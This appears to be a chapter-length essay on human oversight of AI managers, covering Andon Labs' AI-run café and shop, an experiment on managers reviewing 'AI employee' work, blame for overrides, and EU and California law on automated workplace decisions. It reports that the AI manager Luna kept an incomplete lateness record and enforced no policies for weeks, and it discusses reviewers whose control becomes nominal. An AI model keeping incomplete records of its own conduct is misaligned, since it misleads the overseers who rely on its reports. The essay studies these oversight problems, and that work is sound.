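The staff of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had to correct an AI manager called Mona that did too much, whereas in San Francisco the supervisors had to correct one that did too little. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also noticed that fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, and ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches.

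The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see such purchases. They knew the kitchen well enough to recognise a mistake at once, and they could refuse to put eggs in the oven. But they had no control over ordering, so the money had already been spent, and it was easier for them to mock a bad purchase than to prevent it. An owner who wanted them to have more control could let any barista cancel an order within an hour of Mona placing it.

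Employees can't correct a manager's mistakes if they lack the authority to act on their own. The Next Web describes how two members of a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division visited Andon Market in June to buy mugs. Customers there order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. Nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to accept cash, cards or electronic payments. The mugs arrived broken after the visitors had spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna. The employee could see the problem and could have fixed it in a minute with a card reader and permission to use it.

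Staff also can't see every mistake. A barista can see 120 eggs, but not whether Mona has priced the coffee too low for the café to survive. Staff may also be reluctant to report mistakes that benefit them. TechFeed cites an earlier Andon Labs report that Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. One of Luna's employees told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried about the shop's losses than about the dismissal.

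According to InternetUA, the shop lost almost $40,000 in about five months. The owners could have closed it or replaced Luna at any time, so the losses don't show that they had lost control. The Next Web reports that they never expected a profit. They were paying to find out what an AI manager does when people mostly leave it alone.

### Managers who review the work of an "AI employee"

At Andon Market, people reviewed Luna's recommendation before they acted on it. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully the reviewers check, which may depend on what they think they are reviewing. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% worked at organisations that list AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, much as they list people.

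The researchers then ran an experiment and analysed results from the 813 participants who completed it and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Those in human resources checked job descriptions, and those in finance checked budgets. The documents were the same for everyone in a field, but their supposed author varied. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee.

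Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews with a measure called F1, which combines the share of errors that a manager caught with the share of her flags that were real errors:

F1 = 2 × (errors caught) / (flags raised + errors present)

A manager who raises 8 flags on documents with 10 errors, and is right about 4 of them, scores 8/18, or 0.44.

Across all 813 managers, the label made no significant difference to this or any other main outcome. Differences appeared among managers whose own organisations put AI agents on the chart. They scored 0.44 on average when they thought a tool had written the drafts, and about 0.07 (roughly 16%) lower when they thought an AI employee had. In the example above, that is about what would happen if the manager raised 6 flags and was right about 3.

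These managers also passed the work on more often. The experiment paid people for requesting a further review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught more. Half of the managers in this subgroup requested one when the author was labelled a tool, and the AI employee label raised that by 22 percentage points. With the employee label, they also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. One manager the researchers interviewed said of an AI's mistakes, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

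A reviewer who hasn't checked a document well can reasonably ask for another review. This restores control if the next reviewer works carefully. But if the next reviewer also assumes that somebody else is responsible, two people will have signed a document that neither has checked well. A company could dismiss an employee in the same way if the AI recommends it, a store supervisor forwards the recommendation, and the human resources department relies on both.

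The effect rests on a fairly small group. If 23% of the 813 worked for organisations with AI agents on the chart, that is about 190 people, or just over 60 per label. Participants were randomly assigned a label but not a type of organisation, so something else about those organisations might explain why the label mattered there. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI, and none produced the same pattern. Managers might also read a recommendation to dismiss someone more carefully than a budget in an experiment.

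The scores were low under every label, which may matter more than the difference between labels. Even when managers thought they were accountable for a tool's work, the average was only 0.48. They were under time pressure, but so are most people whose job is to approve things. A company that relies on a human reviewer to catch an AI manager's mistakes should expect the reviewer to miss many of them, whatever it calls the AI.

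### Whether control can last

Andon Labs doubts that this kind of protection will last. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, states that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage", and Petersson expects AI to run companies entirely and to employ people. The company has an interest in this prediction because it builds autonomous organisations, but there are good reasons to take the prediction seriously.

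Supervisors may have too many decisions to review. If a chain has 500 shops and the AI manager in each makes 30 decisions a day, the total is 15,000 a day. A person who spends five minutes on each can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so the chain would need more than 150 reviewers, which would defeat much of the purpose of having AI managers. Some senior executives do not seem to be planning for that much review. Goryachev cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 27% of 469 senior executives expected their organisations to operate mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028.

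An AI's good performance also weakens its supervisors' control, as Aghion and Tirole's model implies. A reviewer who has approved 200 sensible recommendations in a row will probably read the next one quickly, and it would be hard to tell from the approval rate whether she had read it at all.

But companies can keep control of the most important decisions without reviewing everything. If each of the 500 shops recommends one dismissal a year, that makes about two per working day, so a single reviewer could spend half a day on each. She could read the shift records, talk to the employee and find out whether the buses had been running. The number of decisions is therefore a strong reason not to review stock orders, such as those for greeting cards, but a weak reason not to review dismissals.

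The reviewer would need information that doesn't come only from the AI. Someone who had relied on Luna's formal record would have seen six late arrivals instead of 17. The missing entries favoured the employee, but an AI manager could as easily leave out the reason somebody was late. The reviewer would also need to act before the decision takes effect. A company can reverse a change of shift the next morning, but an employee who has been out of work for a month may have moved away or taken another job.

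At Andon Market, Luna recommended nothing for weeks, a failure that reviewing recommendations can't catch. Goryachev suggests a report listing every policy an AI has not enforced over a given period, which would have shown the 17 late arrivals in a single line. He also recommends a named human reviewer for each category of decision about people. Wiles and colleagues propose making a person ultimately responsible for each AI agent's work and setting standards that stop people from asking for further reviews instead of checking for themselves.

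Andon Labs' two businesses offer little support to either the pessimists or the optimists. Luna had hired three people before the dismissal. Its supervisors study AI failures professionally, expected to publish what they found and could afford to lose money. An ordinary retailer would have less time to watch and more reason to save on reviewers. Even under this close attention, the lateness continued for weeks. But the supervisors may have held back on purpose to see what Luna would do, and if so, the delay is little evidence of how quickly they could have stepped in. One dismissal can't show how often AI managers dismiss people wrongly, or how often a reviewer would notice.

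Results can also improve while supervisors' control weakens. Suppose 5% of the chain's 500 yearly recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches 40% of those, so 15 people lose their jobs by mistake. If a better model is wrong only 2% of the time, but the reviewer has grown complacent and catches only 20% of its mistakes, that number falls to 8, even though the chain has less effective control than before. If a later update takes the error rate back to 5% and the reviewer is still complacent, 20 people lose their jobs by mistake, and the chain may not notice because the reviewer will have sent back very few recommendations.

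A chain could test how closely its reviewers check cases by using Wiles and colleagues' method. It would occasionally add an invented case to the real ones, such as the proposed dismissal of an employee whose late arrivals all fell on days when the AI had changed the rota overnight. If the reviewers approved the dismissal, the chain would learn, without anyone losing a job, that its control was only nominal.

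## Who is responsible when the AI and the supervisor disagree

If the shift manager sends lorry B first, against the dispatch system's plan, and a delivery is late, her employer can ask why she ignored a system that was right. If she follows the plan and it turns out to be wrong, her employer can ask why she didn't use her own judgement. In both cases, the people judging her know how the night went, which she couldn't have known when she decided.

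Fear of blame can change what she decides. Suppose that she wants only to avoid blame, and thinks the system is right with probability p. Let O be the blame for overruling a system that was right, and F the blame for following one that was wrong. Following it is safer for her when

pO > (1 − p)F

In the earlier example, on nights when a customer had called, the manager was right in 36 of 42 disagreements, so p is 1/7. If O and F are equal, she overrules the system, which is also best for the company. If O is more than six times F, she follows the system and ignores what the customer told her. On ordinary nights the system is right in about 69% of disagreements, but she will overrule it to protect herself if F is more than 2.25 times O. So the company gets good decisions from her only if the two kinds of blame are not too different in size.

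### How jurors judge each choice

The closest evidence on how outsiders assign this blame comes from experiments on medical malpractice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested legal scholars' prediction that doctors who followed unusual advice from an AI would be more exposed to lawsuits. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults, each person judged one of four cases in which a patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

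Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* summarises results showing that when the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice reduced their risk of liability compared with those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection.

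A doctor who rejected standard advice went against both the AI and normal practice, while one who rejected unusual advice went against only the AI. Yet doctors who rejected unusual advice were no safer than those who accepted it. One explanation is that participants gave agreement with the AI about as much weight as agreement with the profession. That would count against the scholars' prediction, and it would mean that following normal practice does not always keep a doctor safe.

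AJMC (2026), an American medical publication, reports that people see radiologists as more liable for missing a finding when they overruled an AI that had flagged it than when no AI was involved. It quotes a suggestion that patients may expect too much of AI. This view of liability may also be reasonable, because a doctor who dismisses a correct warning had more reason to look again than one who got no warning.

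How much an overruled warning should count against the supervisor depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Suppose it flags 100 scans and only five show a real problem. A radiologist who rejects all 95 false alarms and one correct warning has been right in 95 of her 96 disagreements with the AI, but the jury hears about the one she got wrong. A lawyer defending her would want the jurors to know the false alarm rate, and a company judging its shift manager should look at all her overrides rather than the one that went wrong.

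The order of work may matter too. Penn State describes an experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which researchers gave mock jurors a hypothetical malpractice case. They found that how AI fits into a clinician's workflow affects how people see the clinician's liability. AJMC mentions details such as how many times someone reads a scan and whether the AI or the human reads it first. In the warehouse, the manager could enter her own choice before seeing the system's. She could then show that she had thought about the decision, but the log would also record any nights when she gave up a correct choice for the system's.

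Shift managers seldom face juries, and a warehouse has no profession-wide standard of care. Still, these results suggest that blame tends to push people towards following the AI, as the bail judges in Albright's research seem to have expected. This is a problem on nights when the manager knows something that the system doesn't. A company could reduce the problem by having her record her reason for an override at the time, and judging that reason instead of the result.

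### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand, which years of automation had given them little practice at doing in those conditions. Public discussion still focused on the pilots' errors.

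This description fits the bankers who had to defend their software's loan refusals. It would also fit a reviewer who approves 96 of an AI manager's decisions a day and then loses her job over one of them.

Someone has to answer for a wrongful dismissal, and the AI can't. If reviewers could always excuse themselves by showing how little they knew, companies would have a reason to keep them ignorant. Supporters of human control can fairly say that having a named person who may be blamed is better than having nobody.

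This reply shows that somebody must be held accountable, but not that it should be the person nearest the machine. The company can explain the dismissal and compensate the employee whether or not the reviewer was at fault, but punishing the reviewer is fair only if she could have found the mistake and stopped it. She deserves blame if she had half a day for the case and never opened the shift records. But if she had five minutes and only the AI's own summary, most of the blame belongs to whoever set her workload. Similarly, some of the blame at Überlingen belongs to the managers who let the controller work alone.

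Some of the blame can fall on the AI instead of a person. In a study by Wiles and colleagues, some managers assigned more responsibility to the AI when they thought of it as an employee. In the Andon Market dismissal, people raised the matter and approved the result, but headlines described the AI as firing the worker, which drew attention away from the AI's supervisors.

The malpractice experiments can't show how common moral crumple zones are, because the doctors in them were free to accept or reject the advice. A better test would keep the AI's mistake the same and vary only the supervisor's control. Some jurors would read that the supervisor had an hour to check the recommendation, and others that she had 30 seconds and would have lost her bonus for rejecting it. If the two groups blamed her about equally, Elish's worry would be well founded.

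### The power to overrule in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to bring it to a safe stop. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

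These duties don't yet apply to AI that manages people. The National Law Review explains that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date for high-risk systems in employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into other products, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

Even in 2028, the dispute over the lorries may fall outside these articles. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that decides on promotion or dismissal, evaluates workers, or allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. A system that sets the loading order of lorries by traffic and unloading slots does none of these. If it also scores the loader for unfinished tasks, that part probably counts as high-risk. The law might then guarantee the manager a way to reverse the loader's score but not the loading order that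 caused it.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further than the AI Act for people who find work through apps such as Uber or Deliveroo. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers. These overseers need the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job. Article 26 of the AI Act gives overseers authority but no such protection, so a supervisor who fears losing her job for overruling the system may be reluctant to do so.

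Under the directive, only a human may restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or take any other decision that does equivalent harm. The worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person with the authority to deal with it.

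A worker who still disagrees can request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. But the directive requires the correction within two weeks of the original decision, not of the request. On a literal reading, a courier who requests a review on day ten could receive a timely reply on day 24, ten days after the correction was due.

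*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey that suggests why review matters. Nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. The day before the deadline, Simet and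 Bacciarelli counted eight states, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a courier generally can't use one against a private company until national law implements it. The European Commission has urged the remaining states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that don't. It fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

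The directive wouldn't help our loader, even in Estonia, unless he gets his shifts through a platform. It doesn't cover a warehouse that hires its own staff, even if it manages them with similar software.

### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers ordinary employers as well as platforms and already applies in every member state. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person still has the right to have a human step in, to give their own side and to contest the decision.

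The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an algorithm decide and a person sign the result. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from the agency, which scores how likely people are to repay. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have denied making any decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

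In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered where real authority lay rather than relying on the lender's formal authority. Suppose the dispatch system gives each loader a performance score, and a personnel manager dismisses almost everyone who scores below 50. Article 22 may still apply to those dismissals, even though she signs them.

It is harder to say how much she must depart from the scores before she stops drawing strongly on them. Her notes, the time she spent on each file, and whether she had any other information would be better evidence than how often she rejected a score.

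Uber's case was simpler because, according to the Dutch data protection authority, nobody had reviewed the automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022.

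Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the deputy chair of the Dutch privacy authority as saying, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest ever under European privacy law. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

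The fine gives employers a strong reason to have a person review an algorithm's decision to dismiss someone, but less reason to choose a good reviewer, since the drivers' complaint was that there was no reviewer. The AI Act doesn't cover the loading order, and neither does Article 22, because sending lorry A before lorry B has no legal or similarly significant effect on the loader.

### California's No Robo Bosses bills

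California's first attempt at a similar rule was the "No Robo Bosses Act", or SB 7, which would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that he shared the bill author's concerns but thought the rules too broad. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, he also considered them duplicative and potentially harmful to businesses. The firm notes that the bill would have limited the use of AI in scheduling as well.

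The same senator, Jerry McNerney, introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, the next year, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's union federation sponsored the bill and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and possible penalties. The law covers discipline and dismissal but not scheduling, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

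According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies primarily on one, it must have a person corroborate the output. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employee must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on such a system, and can ask for a description of the personal data used in the decision.

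The law also makes violations easier to prove. Once the evidence shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That helps a dismissed loader, who could hardly find out for himself how much weight a manager had given to a score.

The weak point is that the reviewer may corroborate the system's output with the data that produced it, as well as with personnel files, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses. In Cheon and Erickson's research, the tracking system logged an hour of one Amazon worker's work as a break. A reviewer who checked the tracking log would find the break recorded there. She would have to ask the worker or a colleague to discover the mistake, and the law doesn't clearly require her to.

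SB 947 also protects reviewers less plainly than the European directive does. It forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it or help to enforce it. A manager fired for refusing to corroborate a dismissal might persuade the state's Labor Commissioner that this covers her, but the text doesn't mention managers in her position. The civil penalty of $500 per violation is also small next to the cost of careful review. The commissioner and public prosecutors can sue and seek punitive damages, but the law doesn't expressly let workers sue.

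*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) describes a new law that ensures doctors and other licensed providers can use their own professional judgement when AI tools are part of a patient's care. No law in the same legislative package gives a shift manager an equivalent right to overrule the dispatch system.

### What a worker with opposite orders can rely on

These laws cover decisions about workers, such as dismissals, so none of them settles whether the loader should load lorry A or lorry B. Legally, both orders come from his employer, because a dispatch system can't employ anyone. Employees generally have to follow their employer's lawful and reasonable instructions, but that duty doesn't help much when two of them conflict.

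If the company has a written rule about whose instructions take priority, the employee can follow it and point to it afterwards. Without one, his safest course is probably to tell the manager about the conflict and ask her to change the order in the system. If she can't or won't, he can ask her to confirm her order in a message. The message shows that he wasn't simply ignoring the system and makes her responsible for a choice that would otherwise look like his, though it doesn't give her order special legal force.

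The worker's position is clearer if one of the orders is illegal or dangerous. Neither the manager nor the system can make a 16-hour shift without a break lawful. A 1989 EU directive on workplace safety also protects workers who leave their post because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. A load that has started to slide off a forklift would meet this demanding test, but a vague suspicion that a lorry is overweight might not.

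Workers may hesitate to use even a clear right if an algorithm will penalize them for it. Simet and Bacciarelli write that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. They also describe how Deliveroo riders had to go to court in Bologna, where a 2020 ruling found that the company's system had unlawfully reduced workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

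Suppose the loader follows the manager and the system records a missed task. If the company later dismisses him over several such records, Article 22 may help him in Europe, and SB 947 may help him in California from July 2027. If the system only gives him worse shifts, he has less legal protection. SB 947 applies only if he can show that the change was a form of discipline. In Europe, he would have to argue that losing the shifts affected him as significantly as a legal decision would. A platform courier could demand an explanation and a review, once national law provides for them.

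The law also doesn't specify what the dispatch system should do when it disagrees with the manager. Article 14 will require that people can override and stop a high-risk system, but it has no rule on whether the software may refuse an order to falsify a driver's hours. If the system complies, the company is still responsible for the false record, and the manager who gave the order can't blame the software for obeying her. If it refuses, the laws on drivers' hours determine whether she may switch to a system that will comply, and those laws apply to the company whatever software it uses.
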